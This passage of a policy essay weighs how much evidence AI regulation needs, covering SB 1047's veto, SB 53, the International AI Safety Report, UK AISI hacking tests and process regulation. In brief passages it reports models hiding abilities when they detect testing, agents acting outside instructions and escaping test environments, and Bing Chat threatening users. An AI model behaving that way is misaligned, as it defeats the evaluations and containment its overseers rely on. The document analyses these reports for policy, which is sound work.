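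Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that safety protocols must be adopted. His main objection was to the bill's design, which regulated models by size regardless of use, although smaller, more specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Legislators could have addressed this objection by writing a different law, without any research. But Newsom also wrote that a California law had to rest on empirical evidence and science, and that this bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

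Newsom commissioned an analysis, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he would work on it with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers. Courthouse News listed two more advisers, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis and said the veto left companies with no binding restrictions.

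Lofgren praised the veto in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported that members who had offered Congress's work as an alternative to the state bill now faced calls to act.

### Who wanted what evidence

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics published a short manifesto, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They asked for a "high evidentiary standard" if governments pursued "highly committal policy". They did not define "highly committal", but they clearly did not mean all regulation. They thought transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyze risks. They also thought much riskier models were likely in the near future, and they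 wanted an early warning system as soon as possible, with tests in the laboratory and reports of misuse outside it. Finally, they proposed a blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance.

The same seventeen and three others, including Cuéllar and Chayes, published a longer version in *Science* in July 2025. In it they put more weight on how governments could produce evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and protecting outside researchers from lawsuits. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), the lead author, Rishi Bommasani, said the aim was to avoid being paralyzed by a lack of good evidence, and that people had used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance" in the past.

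Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wanted much more evidence before any new rule. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. He wrote that leading academics had taken the same position, but they had asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policy.

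Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They do not oppose all AI regulation. A reviewer for Jotwell reads them as rejecting overly aggressive safety laws, such as SB 1047, but not laws against present harms like deepfakes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal". Narayanan also signed both Bommasani papers.

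### What California's study concluded

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes led the study that Newsom had commissioned and published it in June 2025 as the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Besides observed harm, they counted as evidence historical cases, simulations, and tests in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They also wrote that the evidence on AI's weapons risks and loss of control had grown since their draft in March.

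The nuclear example only partly supports their argument. Physicists could predict the explosion because they had a well-tested theory of fission, and there is no equally well-tested theory for predicting whether people will lose control of an AI system. But the example does show that past casualties are not the only evidence of danger.

The report recommended disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection linked several of its amendments to the report, and noted that SB 53 would only require a developer to disclose whether it could shut a model down. SB 1047 would have required the developer to keep that ability.

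This call for more research therefore led to a decision, which the climate programs of the 1980s and 2000s never did on their own. It is harder to tell whether the research changed anyone's mind. The main recommendations resembled the parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had already liked in August 2024, so California could probably have passed something like SB 53 that year. The study clearly gave the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, a reason to sign SB 53.

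### The cost of a premature rule

Together, the people who ask for evidence first make an argument with four premises: premature rules are costly, untested claims about risk are unreliable, marginal risk is the right thing to measure, and the evidence will come in time.

Lofgren's best example of the harm regulation could do was open-source AI. Small companies build products on models that large companies release for anyone to use, and she expected those releases to stop if the original developers became liable for other people's misuse. Casado, interviewed in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024), called that liability a departure from 30 to 40 years of policy. Dawn Song, who signed both Bommasani papers, counted 120 federal AI proposals in a year and 600 more in the states, and worried that many were rushed and poorly thought through.

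Wiener replied that people had also wrongly predicted that many companies would leave California over its privacy law. That is a fair answer to the warning that companies would leave, but it doesn't address open-source models, which a company can stop releasing without leaving the state.

Setting an evidentiary standard involves what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid this risk, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. They have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be, as Austin Bradford Hill later said of health hazards. Rudner compared a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with a claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The first needs far stronger evidence,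 although the statistics may be identical.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence for that number is good enough.

In 2000 Heather Douglas showed that the problem begins much earlier in the research. Her main case was dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers but counted different numbers of tumors, because some slides were ambiguous. Classing every doubtful slide as a tumor will raise more false alarms, while classing them all as healthy will miss more real harm.

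A small test of an AI model can miss a real increase in risk. Suppose researchers ask 20 novices to plan a dangerous experiment with a model's help and 20 others to do it with a search engine. If the model raises the success rate from 10% to 25%, a trial this small will usually find no statistically significant difference. The researchers could truthfully report that they had found no significant evidence of added risk. The convention behind that report guards against false alarms, which makes sense in a journal but may not when the possible harm is an epidemic.

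By Rudner's reasoning, a ban on releasing a model needs much stronger evidence than a duty to report test results, because a mistaken ban does more damage. It could keep a useful medical model off the market, causing deaths that would go uncounted.

### Can anyone estimate the danger?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways of justifying a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk of a large asteroid strike from physics and the record of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable model for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The experts' median was 3%, compared with 0.38% among people with a strong record of forecasting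 other events.

A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone's estimates for rare events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it.

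How much this matters depends on how the cost of a policy compares with the harm it would prevent. If a measure would prevent harm worth 1,000 times its cost, a probability of harm just over 0.1% justifies it, and all of the middle half of those experts could support it. If the ratio is only 20, the threshold rises to 5%, and more than half of them would reject it. Extinction is so great a harm that almost any probability of it seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning is strongest in this case, because the decision rests entirely on a number that nobody can defend.

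One commenter on the essay at AI as Normal Technology asked whether uncertainty about the risk also undermines claims that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor answer mostly on political grounds. They hold that the burden of proof lies with the government because a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a company that releases a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they might reasonably ask the company for its evidence.

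The argument also fits SB 1047 only loosely. The bill concerned weapons and cyberattacks, for which there are at least some past cases and some tests, and Wiener denied that it was about extinction.

### Risk compared with what?

A model that explains how to grow a bacterium adds little danger if a library book explains the same thing. It therefore makes sense to consider a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. Lofgren's letter cited a 2024 study by Kapoor and others that applied this idea to openly available models. Comparing AI with older tools can also show where to intervene. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted the federal government to control the physical tools needed to make weapons of mass destruction. Such controls would help whether or not the person making a weapon had used AI.

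SB 1047 already contained a version of the test, since it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. SB 53 has a similar exemption, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. So the two sides disagreed less about the test than about who had to apply it. Wiener wanted developers to assess the added risk before releasing a model, while Casado wanted researchers to understand it before legislators wrote new rules.

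Bommasani and colleagues define marginal risk as the additional risk that AI poses to society compared with existing technology such as search engines. Casado, who describes it as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, may mean something different. If AI doubled the number of people who fall for scams, all the extra victims would count towards marginal risk under the first definition, but none might count under the second, because fraud is not new.

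The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose each of ten successive models makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last. Each model looks almost harmless compared with its predecessor, but the tenth makes the attack about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was before the first. SB 1047 avoided this problem by leaving the models it covered out of the baseline. The comparison doesn't help with loss of control, because no earlier technology could escape its operators in this way, so the added risk is the whole risk.

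### Will the evidence come in time?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) direct their strongest criticism at this premise. They argue that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will systematically overlook certain problems.

Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause. Lawyers also warn companies that internal documents about a product's dangers may turn up in court, which gives companies a reason not to write them. Outside research would not reveal what a company had decided not to record.

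Other harms are hard to measure. Developers can train a model to stop making openly racist statements, and the improvement is easy to check. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which such models still showed subtler bias in the words and ideas they associated with different groups. They also cite a review which found that many safety benchmarks mainly measure a model's general capabilities.

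The absence of past disasters can be weak evidence against harms without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and engineers had taken too much comfort in that record. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine flights in a row 39% of the time. The same reasoning weakens Casado's main evidence. He pointed out that some people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, and that much stronger models had since done little harm. The fear about GPT-2 was mistaken, but that is much weaker evidence about later models with abilities GPT-2 never had, and models have become far better at hacking since Casado wrote in December 2024.

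The newsletter Transformer pointed out that, ideally, nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because it will never happen. Bommasani and colleagues can reply that they never required casualties as evidence, and that laboratory tests can show a model has a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. This reply has some support, since by the summer of 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their assessments of how far their newest models might help someone make a biological weapon, without waiting for an attack. But the companies ran these tests themselves and published the results voluntarily.

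A warning also has to leave time for a response. LawAI, a research institute, argues that building the government capacity to oversee very powerful AI will take years, so society cannot wait until such systems exist. California's experience suggests that this estimate is realistic. Wiener published the outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, and its milder successor took effect in January 2026. A legislature that waited for a positive test result might need more than two years to bring a law into force, while companies release new models every few months.

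Casper and colleagues conclude that missing evidence can justify postponing rules on what developers may do, but is a reason to adopt rules that make developers document and report their work. Their position is close to that of the 2025 paper in *Science*, which cites their work.

The critique needs qualifying, because evidence of danger can also be biased. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people who already fear AI are more likely to join the AI safety community, where others reinforce that fear. And if legislators could assume that every harm researchers fail to find is merely hard to measure, no result would count against a rule.

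### Industry ties and familiar phrases

Five of the 2024 manifesto's seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that it did not mention. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded firms such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. Casper and colleagues call this a failure of ethical disclosure, since a policymaker might have read the paper differently had they known who stood to gain.

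The critics are right about the disclosure, and the authors partly corrected the problem by listing many of their company roles in the *Science* paper, including those at World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. But the ties don't show that the argument is wrong. The manifesto also came from people with a record of criticizing the industry, such as Narayanan and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, and its proposals included transparency that many companies would rather avoid. Casado was more candid about his position than the academics were. He told Brice that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should not have been driving the conversation about SB 1047, as he had been.

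Casper and colleagues also ask readers to identify the sources of three quotations that advise waiting for better evidence. The quotations are hard to tell apart, though one is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from Fred Singer's 1990 paper against climate action, and the third is from the House Democrats' 2024 letter about SB 1047.

This makes an uncomfortable point but proves little about motive, because people who want to stall say that the evidence is too weak, and so do honest people when it is weak. If 90% of stallers and 60% of honest skeptics would say it, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of stalling only from 50% to 60%. The examples are also selective, since both historical ones come from disputes in which the skeptics turned out to be wrong. Someone who correctly doubted that Bendectin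 caused birth defects would have sounded much the same.

People who call for waiting are better judged by what else they support than by their wording. Lofgren backed whistleblower protection and public reporting, which someone trying to hide the risks would be unlikely to do. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging this coalition from isolated quotations, and they thank Bommasani and Song for discussions.

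Casper and colleagues have a better case when they criticize the manifesto's four closing milestones as vague. The first is a taxonomy of AI risks, and they point out that a large one already existed. They add that nobody could say what would count as reaching the other three. The milestones also have no dates, so someone who did want to stall could agree to all four and still delay policy indefinitely.

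Both sides question each other's motives. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* argues that groups campaigning for AI safety often help entrench the largest companies, which can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a start-up. But a rule that benefits large companies may still be a good one.

### Who asks for evidence in 2026

Today the demand comes most clearly from investors, who direct it at rules on how companies develop models. *How Should AI Be Regulated*, from a16z, describes the firm's roadmap for federal legislation. The firm argues that existing law should apply to people who use AI to do wrong, and that any new law should be "evidence-based, clearly defining marginal risks". Casado took the same position in 2024.

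Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to argue against drastic measures. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a Berkman Klein Center notice of their May 2026 essay, describes the essay as an account of the downsides of extraordinary intervention in response to new technology. They think getting AI policy right also matters for how democracies will handle later technologies.

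Others have used the argument against the laws that Lofgren preferred. She had called discrimination by AI a demonstrable harm, with ample evidence behind it. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford center on geopolitics and technology, who dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" when discussing the new Trump administration's priorities. He said there had been no massive evidence of such discrimination. The two may have been reading the same studies, but "massive" sets a higher standard than "demonstrable", and neither of them explained why their standard was the right one.

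In Washington, opponents of AI regulation have mostly used the lack of evidence as a secondary argument. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of both measures mainly argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in their race with China, an objection that research on AI risk could not answer.

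The European Union had already passed its AI Act, so the debate there has been about when the rules should start to apply. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. In November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. Its main reason was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Lofgren had made the same complaint about SB 1047. This complaint has an advantage over a general call for more research because everyone can see when the standards are finished.

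## The evidence dilemma in AI risk assessment

The scientists who assess AI risk for governments describe an evidence dilemma, in which governments can act early on thin evidence or wait for firm evidence that may come too late. People who want AI rules to rest on evidence usually assume that it will arrive while it is still useful, but these scientists are less sure.

### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

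The phrase "evidence dilemma" comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a scientific review that governments agreed to support at Bletchley Park in 2023. The first full edition, published in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts and chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traced the dilemma to the speed and unpredictability of AI progress. Measures that governments adopt on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. But if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in what AI can do might leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible".

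The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026 and worded the dilemma differently. It says early action might be "ineffective or even harmful" and might entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence could leave societies vulnerable. The new wording makes the case against acting early a little stronger and the case against waiting a little weaker, since it drops both the sudden leap and the point after which nothing can be done. The change may be merely editorial, but a legislator who read only the summaries would worry slightly more about bad rules in 2026 than in 2025.

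The new edition also drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, on the grounds that the dilemma is most acute where scientists understand least. That is a sensible division of labor, but the first edition had listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were already well established. Someone who reads only the second will think the evidence about AI is weaker than it is.

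Neither edition recommends a policy. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024) had already left it to policymakers to balance AI's risks against its opportunities. This helps explain how Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who disagree about how much evidence AI rules need, could all join the writing group for both editions. It also means governments still have to weigh the drawbacks of any particular measure against the harm it might prevent.

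### Collingridge's older dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say where to steer it. By the time the effects are obvious, people have built industries and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His examples include an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

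Both halves of the dilemma also appeared in the early climate debate, when Suomi warned about waiting and the Nierenberg committee warned about acting without learning.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and he advised governments to favor technologies that they could still change later, so that mistakes would be easy to correct. His advice makes reversibility important for AI, which the wording of the evidence dilemma leaves out. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and remove the safeguards from their copy. By Collingridge's reasoning, a government should want stronger evidence of safety before a company publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model online. However, open models let outside researchers look for flaws, so restricting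 them also slows learning about their risks.

### The United Nations panel

A second international body, a United Nations panel, followed in July 2026 with the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The General Assembly had approved the panel's 40 members in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

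The panel's version of the dilemma is close to Collingridge's. Policymakers need evidence to make important decisions, but it may come too late for them to use. The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and suggested harder tests, better ways of looking inside models, and continued monitoring after release. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel does not prescribe policy. Its support for the idea of an evidence dilemma is not fully independent of the report's, because Bengio chairs the report and is one of the panel's two chairs.

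### Why the evidence lags

One reason is that tests are a poor guide to real use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, leave out much of what makes real work difficult, so a high score often overstates how useful a model will be. Some models have also seen the answers during training. Tests can also understate what a model can do. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested several models' hacking skills, the models were still improving when they reached its limit on computing. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI therefore expects that more computing would have produced better results.

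Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. According to Bengio and colleagues, this became more common in 2025, and it could allow dangerous abilities to go undetected. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has such an ability, and that their test normally detects it 90% of the time. If the test finds nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 2%. But if half of the models with the ability would recognize the test and hold back, they should lower it only to about 12%. As models get better at recognizing tests, reassuring results lose value, but alarming results keep most of theirs, because a model that cannot break into a network can hardly pretend to have done so.

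Developers know about a model before anyone else. The United Nations panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share, which can bias the evidence as well as delay it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's definition of this level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. AISI published its own results on 1 December.

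Some harms appear only when very many people use a model. The panel reports that chatbots that reinforce their users' existing beliefs have been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. If a harm affected one user in 100,000 each week, a week-long trial with 1,000 volunteers would have about a 1% chance of including even one case. Among the billion people who now use conversational AI every week, it would affect 10,000. A trial large enough to find it reliably would be unaffordable, and even after release, somebody would have to connect the scattered cases.

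Finally, new models make old findings out of date. The experts finished writing the first edition of the International AI Safety Report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for a model called o3, which did very well on a reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note reminding readers that AI had improved since the experts wrote. The team then published two shorter updates in late 2025, because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

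### Eight months of hacking tests

AISI's hacking tests show how quickly these findings can become outdated. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model completed half of the steps on average.

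AISI cautioned that the result did not show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the range had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute planned to build harder ranges.

The hardest of these, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had taken over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

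This result has limits too. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Ordinary customers would therefore not get the same performance. Again nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the uncertainty AISI had described in April was much smaller by December, because the models could now find their own way through a more secure network.

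The institute's forecasts became outdated just as quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, or increasing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even that rate, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, although it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

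Scientists took 42 years to halve the estimated range for climate sensitivity. Evidence about AI arrives much faster in calendar time. AISI went from a first success on an easy network to repeated success on a hard one in less than eight months. The carbon dioxide in the air rises by less than half of one percent over eight months.

The more important difference between climate and AI research is how long findings stay accurate. Climate sensitivity hardly changes from one decade to the next, so each study adds to earlier ones, whereas the capabilities of the best AI model change every few months. A government that had planned around GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have been wrong about the next generation of models.

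Schelling's panel expected people to learn about carbon dioxide faster than the problem developed. People are learning quickly about AI hacking, but that problem is developing about as fast, and lawmaking is slower than both, as California showed.

### Established and disputed risks

The dilemma doesn't apply equally to every risk. The table shows what Bengio and colleagues treated as established in February 2026 and what they left open.

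| Risk | Established | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | People already use AI for them | How common and how severe they are |
| Manipulation | AI-written content can change beliefs as well as human writing in experiments | How widely people will use it |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
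| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles still stop people |
| Jobs | No effect on overall employment so far | How many jobs AI will eventually replace |
| Loss of control | Models at the time lacked the necessary abilities | Whether and when later models will have them |

For the first four risks, nobody seriously disputes that AI can contribute to harm, but how much it contributes remains open. A government that wants to punish AI-assisted blackmail faces no evidence dilemma, even though reliable statistics are missing. The dilemma is sharpest for loss of control, where the evidence comes mostly from laboratory studies and theory. The 2025 edition found that some experts considered loss of control implausible within several years, while others thought it likely.

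More data will not always settle a dispute. The United Nations panel cites a study which found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Both findings may be correct, because employers and labor laws differ between countries. Legislators who wait for a single figure on AI and jobs might therefore never get one.

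### Is it a choice between two options?

The evidence dilemma is a choice between acting too early and waiting for conclusive evidence. This framing makes both options mistakes by definition. Nobody proposes to act too early, and few people who ask for evidence insist that it be conclusive. Most proposals fall in between, because evidence can be more or less strong and measures more or less burdensome.

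The warnings about early action also apply to some measures much more than others. A rule can become entrenched only if it is hard to repeal, so a legislature can reduce that danger by giving the rule an expiry date. An ineffective rule does little damage if it is easy to follow. The warning that a rule may do harm matters most for measures such as a ban on releasing a model.

Bengio wrote in 2025 that early warning systems and risk management frameworks "may reduce this dilemma". Some of these call for protective measures when new evidence of risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Britain had taken another partial step in 2023, when it set up AISI on evidence that was thin by today's standards. The institute restricted nobody, and three years later it produced some of the best public evidence on AI hacking.

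Partial steps don't fully remove the dilemma. A company either publishes a model's weights or keeps them, and a government that is unsure about the model still has to decide whether to allow it. Early warnings help only if there is time to act before the harm, and the sudden leap described in the 2025 edition would leave very little. The dilemma is real for irreversible steps and for harms that arrive with little notice, but it is a weaker reason to put off everything else.

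### Does the dilemma favor acting or waiting?

United Nations officials have read the evidence dilemma as a reason to act. When the panel's report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That conclusion was his own, as the panel had only documented evidence and disagreements. *AI explained*, from UNRIC, the UN's information center for Western Europe, describes the dilemma under a headline about why the world needs to act now.

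Guterres's reading assumes that waiting would do more harm than a mistaken rule, which the dilemma itself doesn't establish. The assumption may be true of frontier models, but someone who assumed the opposite could use the same two sentences to argue for patience, and the 2026 edition's stronger warning about harmful interventions would give them some support.

An assessment's omissions can also influence its readers. Both editions of the International AI Safety Report concentrate on risks, and the first states that good policy must also consider AI's benefits, which it does not assess. A reader who sees a long list of dangers, and no estimate of what patients or students would lose from a slower rollout, may favor action more strongly than the risks and benefits together justify. The United Nations panel does discuss benefits. It reports, for example, that AI has helped screen more than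 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes.

### When strong evidence arrived

Hacking is the best case for studying how governments and companies respond once evidence arrives. Anthropic acted before outsiders had much evidence. It considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started a program worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI. Skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. In June Epoch AI concluded that the ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

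The same month, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking and defense within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but in September there was still no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. Experts had not yet seen more exploitation of the newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

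Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had in fact seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Clear evidence of harm came about seven months after the first success on a test network. The software makers who patched during the summer, based only on tests and discovered flaws, were right not to wait for the attacks.

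The attacks don't confirm everything the tests suggested, though. The attackers often used cheap open models and existing hacking software to exploit familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The resulting extra harm counts as marginal risk under Bommasani and colleagues' definition, but may not under Casado's.

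The official response to the December test was also advice. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organizations that frontier AI had changed the risks they all faced and urged them to reassess their defenses. The evidence thus led quickly to the measures that need the least evidence to justify. A company can patch its software without waiting for anyone else, and the patch is useful no matter who discovers the flaw. None of these steps limited what AI developers could build or release.

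Companies have reversed the usual demand for evidence on biological weapons by taking precautions unless they can show that the danger is absent. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra's hacking ability in August 2026. This standard works well when evidence is slow to arrive, but the United Nations panel notes that developers set the thresholds themselves and that nobody outside the companies verifies them. A company under commercial pressure could relax its own standard.

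Some evidence also emerged on loss of control, the most disputed risk. Martin reported that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed login details. In August AISI reported that agents had acted outside their instructions during one of its own exercises, which involved seven models and 122 runs. The institute had given the agents internet access to match what a human attacker would have.

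The testers had asked these models to hack, so the incidents are weak evidence of how a model would behave when given ordinary office work. But they show that models can leave a test environment that people expected to contain them. Stronger barriers around such tests would cost little, and this evidence is enough to justify them, though it is far from enough to settle whether people will lose control of AI.

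## Rules that produce evidence and triggers set in advance

A government that lacks evidence about AI can order companies to produce some and decide in advance what it will do if the results are alarming. It can do both before it knows how dangerous AI is, so even people who want strong evidence before any costly rule could support these steps.

### Substantive and process regulation

Casper and colleagues divide AI rules into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a dangerous model. Process regulation governs how developers work, mostly by requiring them to document, test and report. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation.

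Based on this distinction, they conclude that missing evidence can sometimes justify postponing a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting duties now. In the earlier worked example, too, the best choice was a step that imposed little burden and made an answer more likely.

The distinction also helps answer Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it regulated models by size regardless of use. Casper and colleagues accept that training cost and computing power can be poor measures of danger, and would want careful cost-benefit analysis before a government banned anything on that basis. But if a rule only requires companies to register large models, a badly placed threshold causes, at worst, some unnecessary paperwork.

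In practice, the two kinds of regulation overlap. A law that requires a company to write a safety plan is process regulation. If the law also requires the company to follow its plan, and the plan rules out releasing certain models, the law enforces a limit on what the company may do. But the company chose that limit and could have chosen a weak one.

### Fifteen goals and a scorecard

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for process regulation. The first is a government institute that studies AI risks and tests models. Nine more are duties for developers to register or document. Developers would register frontier models, describe their intended uses, assess their risks, have outsiders do the same, plan how to reduce those risks, and monitor the models after release. They would also document their security, computing power and any procedures for shutting a model down.

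Under two of the goals, officials would see all of this paperwork, the public would see a redacted version, and courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors. The last three goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting.

The documents are meant to change developers' behavior as well as inform officials. If every developer had to keep such records and a court could compare them, the company with the least documentation would look careless. This effect is plausible but untested for AI, since none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined in February 2025 had given courts this power. The table shows how many of the 15 goals each jurisdiction had met.

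| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met or proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
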